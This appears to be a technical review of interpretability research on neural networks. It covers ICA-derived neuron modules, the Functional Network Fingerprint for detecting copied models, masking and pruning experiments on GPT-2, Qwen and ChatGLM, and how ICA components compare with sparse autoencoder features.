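When each neuron represents several features, two networks can have the same features and still look different. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate the size of this effect in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes n uncorrelated features equally, the best possible correlation between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If both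 networks mix features in pairs, but one pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the best correlation is 0.5.

In one experiment, small networks learned to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different random starts combined the features differently. Comparing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons sharply raised the one-to-one matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for those with 8, possibly because these networks had learned few features in common.

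Results for full-sized image models were similar but less consistent. SAE features matched better than neurons in the deep layers of two architectures, but worse in a middle layer of one of them. Longon and colleagues note that they could not observe how these models combine features, so the SAEs may have created new similarities instead of uncovering hidden ones.

Comparing whole layers has the same problem. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), calculates how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compares these similarities with another model's. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *FNF*, analyse CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. If two networks encode the same n features in m neurons each, using unrelated random weights, their expected CKA is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than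 n. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, it is about 0.09, even though both networks represent the same features. Two networks that share only some of their features can have a higher CKA if they compress their features less.

Random weights are close to a worst case, because networks with similar training may also arrange their features similarly. In tests on pairs of pretrained image models, SAE features usually predicted the other model's activations better than raw activations did. However, the researchers trained each pair's SAEs to reconstruct both models' activations from either model's, which may explain some of this advantage.

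ICA can undo only part of this mixing. If one model's activations are a rotated copy of another's, temporal ICA recovers the same token courses from both. But under superposition there are more features than components, and the components may combine features differently in each model. So a weak match between two models' components is poor evidence that the models share no features.

### The Functional Network Fingerprint

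The Functional Network Fingerprint (FNF), the method that Liu and colleagues introduced in *FNF*, is meant to detect whether a developer has copied and disguised someone else's model. It has four steps:

1. Run the same ten WikiText-2 articles through both models, and use ICA to extract 64 modules from one transformer block in each.
2. For each text, average the activations of a module's neurons at every token. This gives one activity course per module and text.
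3. Calculate Spearman's correlation between every module of one model and every module of the other, separately for each text.
4. Average each pair's correlations over the ten texts, and take the largest of the 4,096 averages as the score.

Liu and colleagues compare ranks because they are interested in trends. They argue that Pearson's correlation, which compares values, can be misleadingly high for courses that are numerically similar but develop differently.

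Extreme activations are a clearer reason to use ranks. Suppose two activation courses over 300 tokens are unrelated noise with a variance of 1, except that both have a value of 100 at the first token. This shared spike raises their Pearson correlation to about 0.97 but adds only about 0.01 to their Spearman correlation.

The same property makes ranks a poor way to match rare components. If two modules are always active on the same 1% of tokens and vary independently on the rest, their Spearman correlation is only about 0.03. FNF is therefore likely to miss shared components like the one for "after" in GPT-2 Small and to favour those that vary throughout a text.

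The table shows some of the scores. The first four models compared with LLaMA2-7B-chat descend from the same base model, and the token counts give the amount of further training.

| First model | Second model | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Chat version of the first | 0.949 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-v1.5 | Same base, 370 million tokens | 0.596 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Same base, 13 billion tokens | 0.964 |
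| LLaMA2-7B-chat | CodeLlama-7B | Same base, 500 billion tokens | 0.918 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Llemma-7B | Same base, 700 billion tokens | 0.833 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Amber | Trained independently | 0.302 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | OpenLLaMA-7B | Trained independently | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Same series | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Same series | 0.465 |
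| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LLaMA3-8B | Different family | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ChatGLM3-6B | Different family | 0.173 |

Liu and colleagues regard a correlation above 0.5 as strong. All the models known to descend from a common base score above that threshold, and all the pairs from different families score below it. Vicuna had the least further training of the four but the lowest score, so the score does not simply measure the amount of further training.

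FNF also detected deliberate attempts to disguise a model, such as reordering its neurons, which left the score above 0.99. When the researchers removed half of a model's parameters, the score against the original ranged from 0.501 to 0.969, depending on the model and pruning method. Mistral-7B scored 0.574 against SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had built it from Mistral's weights by increasing the number of layers from 32 to 48.

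### What the best of 4,096 pairs can show

The score is the maximum of many values, so it would be above zero even for unrelated models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) describe this effect for the maximum over pairs of layers in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In simulations with pure noise, the highest similarity between two models grew with the number of layers, and correcting each pair of layers separately did not remove the increase.

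A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be for FNF. If the tokens of a 300-token text were independent, the correlation between two unrelated courses would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. Averaging over ten texts reduces this to 0.018, and the largest of 4,096 such averages would be about 0.07. But neighbouring tokens are not independent. If each text contained only as much information as 30 independent tokens, the largest average would be about 0.21, which is OpenLLaMA's score. Chance could therefore explain some of the low scores in the table, but it is unlikely to explain those above 0.8.

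Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the inputs of one model, recalculating the whole table of similarities, and recording its maximum. Repeating this many times shows how high the maximum gets by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this with 500 shuffles for each pair of models. Liu and colleagues report no such test for FNF.

Shuffling single tokens would be too lenient a test, because it destroys the dependence between neighbouring tokens. Gröger and colleagues warn that shuffles of grouped samples need to preserve the samples' structure. For FNF, an analyst could instead compare the first model's activity on one text with the second model's activity on another, after cutting both to the same length. Ten texts can be paired in more than 1.3 million ways without matching any text to itself.

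This test would also reveal matches that depend only on position. If a module in each model becomes steadily more active towards the end of every text, the two have a Spearman correlation of 1 whatever the texts are about. Averaging over texts does not remove this correlation, because the pattern recurs in all of them. Two modules could also match only because both respond to commas and full stops. An analyst could check for this by recalculating the score without the punctuation tokens.

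When Liu and colleagues fed random tokens to LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B, the score was still 0.743, compared with 0.872 for encyclopedia articles in the same experiment. They present this as a sign that the method is robust, which is fair if the aim is to detect copying. But it also shows that two modules can match closely on meaningless text, so a high score is weak evidence that they share a linguistic function.

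The score depends on a single pair of modules, so a high score also does not show that the two full sets correspond. When the researchers applied LLaMA2-7B-chat's 64 modules to Vicuna, matching neurons by number, the average correlation was 0.32, well below the best pair's 0.596. They acknowledge that some modules are inconsistent even between related models. For Amber, the best-matching pair of modules shared no neurons. To compare whole sets, an analyst could pair the 64 modules one-to-one and report all 64 correlations.

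The procedure may miss real matches for two reasons. First, it takes a plain average of a module's neurons, which can distort a component's token course. Second, FNF uses only the largest positive correlation, so a strong negative correlation between modules in different models cannot determine the score.

### Tokenisers, texts and the choice of models

Spearman's correlation requires two lists of equal length, but models with different tokenisers often produce lists of different lengths. Liu and colleagues use the same token count for both models in their equations and do not explain how they aligned such models. The notation may just be imprecise, since they also use the same number of neurons for both models, which is wrong for several of the pairs they tested.

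The method of aligning the time courses could affect the main comparison. If the researchers cut the longer time course to match the shorter one, and one tokeniser produced 5% more tokens, the two would be ten tokens out of step after 200 tokens. This would lower the scores between model families but leave most related models unaffected, because they share a tokeniser. Averaging over whole words would avoid this.

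Liu and colleagues also require corresponding modules to show moderate to strong correlations in most of the texts before they consider two models related, so that one unusual article cannot decide the result. Using 100 texts instead of ten barely changed the score for ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B (0.578 instead of 0.580). Text length had a larger effect, and the score for LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B fell to 0.435 with sentences of about ten tokens.

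The number of components also affects the score. ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B scored 0.320 with ten components per model, 0.620 with 40 and 0.510 with 128, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 makes sense only for some settings.

Liu and colleagues report scores for only seven pairs that they treat as unrelated, all below 0.5. Even if these were independent trials, zero errors in seven would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 35%. In October 2026, Tang, Wu and colleagues tested other fingerprinting methods, but not FNF, on 672 unrelated pairs in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. Three methods based on internal activations wrongly classed most of those pairs as related.

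Seven pretrained models, none derived from another, had CKA values between 0.61 and 0.80 after a correction for small samples. When the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that training made the models more similar in how they relate one input to another. This is compatible with low FNF scores, because CKA compares whole layers and does not require any single module to match.

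Tang and colleagues class Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as unrelated because neither derives from the other, whereas Liu and colleagues count models of different sizes in the same series as relatives. If the smaller Qwen models did not inherit weights from the 7B model either, their scores of 0.537 and 0.465 are evidence that separately trained models can develop similar modules when their data and training methods are similar. A shared tokeniser could also have raised these scores.

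### Matching components between languages

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) combined a reliability check with a significance test in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They studied word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers. Their group was three separately trained sets of FastText embeddings, one each for English, Japanese and Chinese. Each component had a strength for every word rather than for every token.

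The data for each language consisted of 50,000 words, each represented by 300 numbers. A multilingual dictionary matched 6,903 of these words across the three languages, and the rest were frequent words chosen separately for each language. The researchers ran ICA ten times per language and used Icasso to sort the results into 300 clusters. If a stability index above 0.8 marks a reliable component, 118 of the 300 were reliable for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese.

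To compare the languages, they took the central components of the 118 most stable clusters in each language. Only 64 Japanese and 104 Chinese clusters had passed the stability threshold of 0.8, so this set included 54 less stable components from Japanese and 14 from Chinese. They matched the components with Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's test, setting both error rates at 1%.

| Languages in the group | Groups | Components |
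|---|---|---|
| English, Japanese and Chinese | 26 | 78 |
| Japanese and Chinese | 10 | 20 |
| English and Japanese | 7 | 14 |
| English and Chinese | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 47 | 120 |

The 120 matched components are 34% of the 354 in the comparison. Many of the groups had a clear theme. In one, the top English words were "boat", "sail" and "buoy", the Japanese words meant "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling", and the Chinese words meant "fisherman", "sampan" and "whaling". Other groups concerned religion, film, mathematics and the army. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka see this as support for the idea that some dimensions of meaning are universal.

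These matches can be statistically significant but weak. Two components needed a correlation of only 0.147, or about 2% of shared variance, to start a group, and others could join at 0.111. It is unclear which words the researchers compared. The method requires translated pairs, but the matrices they describe contain all 50,000 words. If they used all of them, two components that agreed perfectly on the shared words and not at all on the others would correlate at only about 0.14.

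Five people fluent in all three languages judged whether the matched components had similar meanings. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.364, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers interpret this as fair agreement between their components and human judgement. However, kappa measures how much the judges agreed with one another, not how often they accepted the matches. The reported agreement expected by chance, 0.531, implies that the judges gave one answer about 62% of the time, but it doesn't show whether that answer was "similar" or "not similar".

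The researchers also tried BERT, a language model whose representation of a word depends on its context. ICA did not converge, mainly because they had too little parallel text in the three languages, so their results cover only fixed word embeddings.

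## What happens when the neurons in a module are removed or kept

ICA finds neurons that are active together, but a model may not depend on them. To test whether it does, researchers disable the neurons in a module, or disable all the others, and measure how well the model performs. The group in these experiments is a set of texts run through one model. The researchers use the modules from those texts directly, without comparing them with components from individual texts.

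### Masking modules in GPT-2

In the main study, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks, such as sorting AG News items into four topics and judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2). They then masked modules, stopping the neurons in them from responding to the text. On AG News, where accuracy was 0.861 without masking, they masked ten modules one at a time.

| Module | Neurons masked | Accuracy |
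|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.664 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.675 |
| 8 | 55 | 0.704 |
| 3 | 57 | 0.839 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.847 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.848 |
| 6 | 29 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 37 | 0.854 |

Removing any one of four modules lowers the model's performance by 16 to 29 percentage points, while removing any of the other six lowers it by about 2 points at most. Size does not explain the difference. Modules 1 and 5 are almost equally large but differ in their effect, and removing the largest module has little effect.

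The losses are also not additive. The four modules with large losses lowered accuracy by a total of 83 points when masked separately, but masking all ten modules together gave an accuracy of 0.556, only 2 points below the result for module 5 alone. Perhaps these four modules share the neurons that matter. In a later experiment on AG News, the ten modules contained only 86 different neurons, although the sizes in the table add up to 366. If these are the same modules, module 10 contains 72 of the 86 neurons. Since masking module 10 does little damage, the large losses probably depend on masking some of the 14 neurons outside it.

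For all eight tasks, Liu and colleagues compared masking ten modules with masking a random 15% of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons (about 1,380). The modules made up less than 2% of the neurons. Scores are accuracies, except for the question-answering task SQuAD, which uses an F1 score.

| Task | Unmasked | Random 15% masked | Ten modules masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| AG News | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
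| SQuAD | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 |
| CoLA | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.577 |
| QNLI | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| MNLI | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.600 |
| QQP | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.810 |
| MRPC | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |

On SST-2, masking the modules left the model's accuracy little better than chance. The comparison with random neurons is good evidence that the modules contain important neurons. But it does not show that these neurons are important as a group, because the random neurons were not matched to the modules by activity or layer.

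### Models that stopped answering

The two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B, answered prompts without fine-tuning. With ten modules masked, Qwen scored 0.000 on five of seven tasks. ChatGLM scored 0.142 on SST-2 and below 0.05 on every other task.

Several of these tasks offer only two answers, so guessing would score about 0.5. A score of zero is far more likely to come from outputs that contained no valid answer, and so counted as wrong, than from a model choosing the wrong answer every time. This seems to have happened even without masking. On QNLI, a two-choice task about whether a sentence answers a question, the unmasked Qwen scored 0.395 and the unmasked ChatGLM 0.107.

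ChatGLM's output supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues asked it to summarise a news article while they masked its modules one at a time. With module 5 masked, it kept repeating "12,000,000", and with module 9 masked, it produced a few stray symbols. With module 1 masked, it still wrote a fairly fluent summary, although this was the largest module, with 4,016 neurons. It also wrote coherent text under a random 15% mask, mostly copied from the article.

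The zeros are therefore evidence of a general breakdown. They do not show that a module has a particular function, such as recognising sentiment. Showing that would require finding that masking a module harms one task but spares others. The first version of the study, from February 2025, does not report such a test.

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues revised the study to add experiments that amplified the neurons in modules. They report that this can improve a model's performance overall or on specific tasks. This may be better evidence of function, because general damage cannot explain an improvement. The results would still need to be compared with the effect of amplifying equally active neurons from outside the modules.

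### A few neurons can ruin a model

Other researchers have caused similar breakdowns without looking for modules. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal is catastrophic. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the neurons to zero in that order until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.)

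In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the models from the main study, zeroing five neurons raised the perplexity on encyclopedia text from 11 to 3,340. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing three to seven neurons reduced the scores on seven benchmarks to 0.0000, even on the two that were multiple-choice. Qin and colleagues accepted answers only in a set format on one of those two and marked incoherent output as wrong on the other.

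Most of the critical neurons were outputs of the step that compresses the MLP's result, which is also where Liu and colleagues recorded activations in the main study. Removing a module that happens to contain a set of these critical neurons could therefore ruin a model, whatever the module's other neurons do.

A random control would almost never reveal this problem. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons. Zeroing any three of them raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, while zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. A random 15% of neurons would include all four only once in about 2,000 draws. The same effect could explain why removing one module does much more damage than removing another of similar size, since one may contain a complete set of critical neurons and the other only part of it.

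ICA may select such neurons for a reason unrelated to grouping, since without scaling, neurons whose activations vary widely pass the threshold more easily. The ranking by response to noise also favours neurons with large changes in activation. Qin and colleagues got the same results at three levels of numerical precision, and argue from this that their neurons are not merely outliers in scale. The matching results rule out rounding errors, but they do not show that the neurons have ordinary activations.

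When Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest activations, they did far less damage than when they masked the small sets chosen by their own method. An activity-matched control should therefore match how much neurons vary as well as how strongly they are active on average.

#### Removing a neuron or removing its average

The result can also depend on the value that replaces a masked neuron's activation. Liu and colleagues do not say what value they used, but the usual choice is zero. ICA subtracts each neuron's mean before finding components, so a module describes how neurons vary around their means. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its mean, which ICA did not analyse.

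In some models, certain activations matter for their average value. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the few enormous values in the residual stream, which can be 10,000 times the typical size. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B lowered its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting the same four to their average values left the accuracy unchanged, and so did zeroing four values of typical size. The model used these large values as constants that hardly depend on the text.

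GPT-2 seems to depend less on massive activations. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wide range of models. Zeroing the massive activations raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity from 7 to more than 18,000, but changed GPT-2's by no more than 0.15. Massive activations could therefore plausibly explain why some large models collapse, but they are a poor explanation for GPT-2's results. However, Owen and colleagues changed only individual extreme values, while masking a module disables its neurons at every token.

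Replacing masked neurons with their averages would separate the two possibilities. If the model still failed, it would need the variation that ICA describes. The first token should have its own averages, as in Owen and colleagues' work, because activations there can be much larger than elsewhere.

#### One dimension that solves a task

A more relevant result for GPT-2 comes from Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), who fine-tuned the model on SST-2 in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* and classified reviews using only the highest-variance entry of the sentence's representation. A simple cut-off on this entry gave an accuracy of 91.69%, compared with 91.77% for the full model. Each entry of GPT-2's residual stream receives one MLP output from each of the 12 layers, so a few neurons in a module could be enough to disturb it.

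This could explain why masking under 2% of neurons was so harmful on SST-2, but it does not fit every task. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, the best entry alone gave 86.9%, close to the full model's 89.4%, yet masking the modules lowered the score by only 7 points. The model may also store the answer outside that entry.

The same pattern appears in BERT, an older language model. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling one or two outlier dimensions drastically reduces its performance, while disabling random dimensions has almost no effect.

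#### A control for activity

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, made the comparison that the main study lacks. They set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models to zero and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They chose the neurons in three ways:

| Choice of neurons | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
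| Random | Less than 1% |
| Highest activation | At least 20% |
| Strongest correlations with other neurons | 45% to 70% |

Selecting neurons by activity alone also finds ones that matter, so part of the contrast with random neurons can be explained without any information about groups. But removing neurons chosen by co-activation did more damage in all five models, which supports the idea that co-activation carries extra information about which neurons matter.

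The support for modules is indirect, because Zheng and colleagues ranked individual neurons by their total correlation with the rest of the layer and did not divide them into groups. In the two models they examined, nearly 40 of the 50 most connected neurons were among the most connected for every text. Such neurons could appear in many modules regardless of the text's topic. To test whether the grouping itself matters, an analyst could compare the damage from removing real modules with the damage from removing shuffled modules of the same size, layers and variability.

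### Keeping only the modules

Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping every neuron that belonged to at least one module and masking the rest. They extracted between 10 and 512 components and concluded that about 10% of neurons are enough for acceptable performance.

Whether this is true depends on the task and on what counts as acceptable. The table shows the smallest set tested in GPT-2 that scored no more than one percentage point below the unmasked score.

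| Task | Unmasked score | Neurons kept | Share of all neurons | Score with the rest masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.794 | 759 | 8% | 0.811 |
| QQP | 0.876 | 865 | 9% | 0.877 |
| SQuAD | 0.340 | 945 | 10% | 0.331 |
| MNLI | 0.685 | 1,242 | 13% | 0.686 |
| AG News | 0.861 | 1,281 | 14% | 0.860 |
| SST-2 | 0.916 | 1,357 | 15% | 0.916 |
| CoLA | 0.778 | 2,109 | 23% | 0.778 |
| QNLI | 0.875 | 3,168 | 34% | 0.874 |

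Only three of the eight tasks reach this standard with about 10% of the neurons. QNLI comes within two points with 2,111 neurons, which is 23% of the total. ChatGLM needs 10% of its neurons for AG News and 19% for SQuAD.

"Neurons" here means MLP outputs. Removing them leaves the attention layers and the expanded middle of each MLP intact, so a model that keeps 10% of its neurons is still much larger than a tenth of its original size. In GPT-2, deleting 90% of the outputs would remove at most about 45% of the MLP weights, because the first half of each MLP would still have to run.

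The experiment also has no control for the number of neurons kept. Scores usually rose with the number of neurons, but extracting more components did not always yield more neurons. On SST-2, for example, 64 components gave 391 neurons and an accuracy of 0.797, while 128 components gave 253 neurons and an accuracy of 0.682. In six of the eight tasks, larger sets of neurons always scored higher than smaller ones. Keeping the same number of random or highly variable neurons might have worked just as well. Liu and colleagues claimed in the abstract of the first version that a subset of modules is enough, but the abstract of the January 2026 revision no longer includes this claim.

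On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, the larger models' scores don't measure grammatical judgement. Qwen and ChatGLM both scored exactly 0.6913 with 64, 128, 256 and 512 components, although the number of retained neurons varied by thousands. That is the share of acceptable sentences in the standard validation set (721 of 1,043), so the models almost certainly called every sentence acceptable. The unmasked Qwen had the same score, so there was no grammatical judgement for the modules to preserve.

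GPT-2 shows the opposite pattern when only ten modules are kept. Its score of 0.308 corresponds to 321 correct answers, one fewer than the number of unacceptable sentences, so it probably labelled nearly every sentence unacceptable.

Qwen's results on AG News again suggest that a model can lose and regain the ability to give a valid answer all at once. The score was 0.006 with 7,423 neurons and 0.728 with 10,274, slightly above the unmasked model's 0.719. If the model were gradually recovering knowledge about news topics, the score would be unlikely to jump like this.

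### Pruning with a union of modules

In their August 2025 pruning paper, Liu and colleagues used modules to decide which parts of a model to delete permanently. They worked on the gate and up projections inside the MLP, one layer at a time. These projections are less fragile than the MLP output. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues found that masking the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in these projections raised perplexity only from 18 to 43, while masking three critical neurons raised it to 1.7 million.

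The group consisted of 3,200 texts from WikiText-2, divided into 80 batches of 40. Liu and colleagues extracted 128 components from each batch, which gives 10,240 modules per layer, and protected the union of their neurons. Unlike a template, a union includes neurons that pass the threshold only once, so it grows with the number of batches. If a neuron has an independent 5% chance of entering a module in each batch, it has a 46% chance of being in the union after 12 batches and a 98% chance after 80.

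With enough batches, a union could therefore protect almost the whole layer from deletion. Liu and colleagues pruned exactly 20% or 30%, but they do not explain how they adjusted the union to reach these figures. They may have raised the threshold. If they instead ranked neurons by how many modules contained them, the result would be closer to a consensus across batches than to a union.

Using more texts brought little benefit. With 480 texts, or 12 batches, LLaMA2-7B-chat had a perplexity of 18.15 after 20% pruning. The full procedure gave 17.98, and the lowest value came at around 1,500 texts. The number of components mattered more, but not in a regular way. In a test on Vicuna-7B with a single batch, the perplexities were these:

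| Components | 10 | 20 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 22.3 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 20.2 |

The most informative comparison is with FLAP, an earlier method that ranks neurons individually by how much their activations fluctuate, so it provides something like the activity control that the masking experiments lack. FLAP also adds a constant, called the bias compensation, to make up for the average contribution of the neurons it deletes. Liu and colleagues tested both methods with and without this compensation. The table gives perplexities on WikiText-2, where lower is better. Before pruning, they were 11.3 for Vicuna and 11.6 for LLaMA2.

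| Model and share pruned | Modules | FLAP | Modules, with compensation | FLAP, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 20% | 16.4 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat, 20% | 18.0 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, 30% | 26.0 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat, 30% | 29.0 | 29.5 | 25.5 | 23.9 |

At 20%, modules did slightly better in all four comparisons. At 30%, the results were mixed without compensation, and FLAP did clearly better on both models with it. There was a similar reversal on six benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, where, with compensation, modules did better in 7 of the 12 comparisons at 20% but only 1 of 12 at 30%.

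The modules' advantage shrank as pruning became more severe. If modules identified groups that have to stay together, it should have grown, because a method that ranks neurons individually would break up more groups. The test is not clean, since FLAP can compare neurons across layers and the module method prunes each layer separately. But a simple measure of individual variability performed about as well as modules at 20% pruning and mostly better at 30%.

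## What components respond to, and how they compare with sparse autoencoder features

Masking a module can show that a model depends on the module's neurons, but not what those neurons respond to. To find out, an analyst has to read the text where a component is strong, guess what the passages have in common, and test the guess. Liu and Han did this for the same three models whose kurtosis they measured: Qwen 3.5 2B Base, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They treated a large collection of texts as the group and computed components from the pooled tokens, separately for every layer of each model. They used individual texts only as examples and tests, so they did not compute individual components for each text.

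### How a component gets its label

The labelling starts from a component's score at each token, which is its value in the token course. The annotator then works through these steps:

1. Read the passages around the tokens with the highest absolute scores, keeping positive and negative scores apart, because each side gets its own label.
2. If the pattern is unclear, look at tokens with middling and near-zero scores, and at the opposite side.
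3. Propose a short label. Write sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not.
4. If the component seems to depend on context, remove the preceding text bit by bit and see when the score collapses.
5. Revise the label until it fits all the evidence, and rate confidence in it as high, medium, low or unclear.

Component 17 in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small shows why the third step matters. Its negative side first received the label "Scientific research, Citation". The annotator tested it with four prompts:

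| Prompt | Expected to activate? | Score | Rank among components |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smith, J., & Lee, K. (2021)." | Yes | −9.5 | 1 |
| A formatted reference to a 2017 paper by Vaswani, with its title | Yes | −16.0 | 1 |
| A sentence calling "Smith and Lee (2021)" a fictional patent citation | No | −2.1 | 14 |
| A sentence about Vaswani and the same 2017 paper | No | +0.1 | 639 |

ICA scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so −16.0 is an extreme value. The second and fourth prompts concern the same paper, but only the formatted reference activates the component. The component therefore seems to respond to the format of a reference list, and the words "scientific research" in the label are misleading. A second expert later narrowed the label to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference, but this does not quite fit either, because the first prompt has no title.

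Test prompts are most informative when they differ in only one respect. For a component labelled "Gaming language", a sentence of advice about fighting a dragon scored 21.5, while a sentence with the same structure about leaving a dinner scored 0.2.

An annotator also has to remember that a component's activation at a token depends only on the text up to that token. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph in which the word "bank" occurs four times, the last time in "a bank of earth holding the river in place". Financial components were still among the strongest at that last "bank" in several layers of GPT-2 Small. The words about earth and the river come after the token, and the text before it had just mentioned a bank with accounts and vaults, so the activation looks like a mistake only to someone reading the whole sentence.

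### An audit of 150 components

To see how often this procedure succeeds, Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model and had experts label the side of each component that had the strongest example.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

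Of the components with a recorded type, 54 responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others responded to spelling, sentence structure, document topic or repetition of earlier text.

A second expert then wrote new matched prompts for each of the 127 high-confidence labels and rated the support for each label from 0 to 10. The expert found 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported. In total, 112 labels scored at least 8.

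These results are good evidence that people can find testable descriptions for most components. But the second expert started from the first label, so the audit does not show that two people would independently choose the same label. The sample also excluded components that had not converged and covered only one side of each component. More importantly, nobody labelled random directions, single neurons or SAE features by the same procedure, so the 85% success rate has no baseline.

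Six of the eight unclear components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, but only one of the 127 components labeled with high confidence did. ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another, so a component with excess kurtosis near 0 may be an arbitrary mixture with no single pattern to describe.

### How much context a component needs

Some components respond to a word wherever it appears, while others depend on what came before. Liu and Han measure this with the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens a component needs before it responds.

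A component's ERF is the average length, in tokens, of the shortest texts that reproduce its strong responses. The average covers the tokens where the component's score has the same sign as its strongest score and is more than half as large, typically about 20 tokens. For each of these, the model runs again on the token alone, then on that token and the one before it, and so on up to 11 tokens, until the component is back among the 15 with the highest absolute scores, with its original sign. If three tokens need texts of 1, 2 and 6 tokens, the ERF is 3. A token for which the component never returns counts as 11.

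The component for "after" in GPT-2 Small has an ERF of 1, because the word alone is enough to activate it. A component that responds to references to a spokesperson has an ERF of 5.3. In Gemma, a component for referring back to one of two alternatives has an ERF of 8.6. Components with small ERFs dominate the early layers, but many also occur in late ones. Those that need the most context are often most common in the middle layers.

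The measure is less reliable for very short contexts because cutting the text also moves the token to the beginning, where activations can be unusual. A component may therefore fail to reappear for reasons unrelated to the missing context.

Components with higher excess kurtosis tend to have smaller receptive fields. The Spearman correlation between kurtosis and receptive field size ranged from −0.41 to −0.50 across the three models. High-kurtosis components are often active at only a few tokens, and any word these tokens share is easy to spot in a list of examples. This may explain why Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found slightly better interpretability scores for directions with higher kurtosis. (They report a correlation of 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table.) Because ICA searches for non-Gaussian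 directions, it favours the kind of component that is easiest to label.

### What a sparse autoencoder does differently

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activities z, then uses the list to reconstruct x:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets many of the activities to zero. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, training minimises

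‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ_k |z_k|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at each token. A larger α gives sparser features and a less accurate reconstruction.

SAEs differ from ICA mainly in capacity. ICA can find at most 768 components in a layer of GPT-2 Small. One of the SAE features that Liu and Han compare them with is number 29,658, so that SAE's dictionary is at least 38 times as large.

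ICA with as many components as dimensions reproduces the data exactly, because it only changes the coordinate system. An SAE's reconstruction loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

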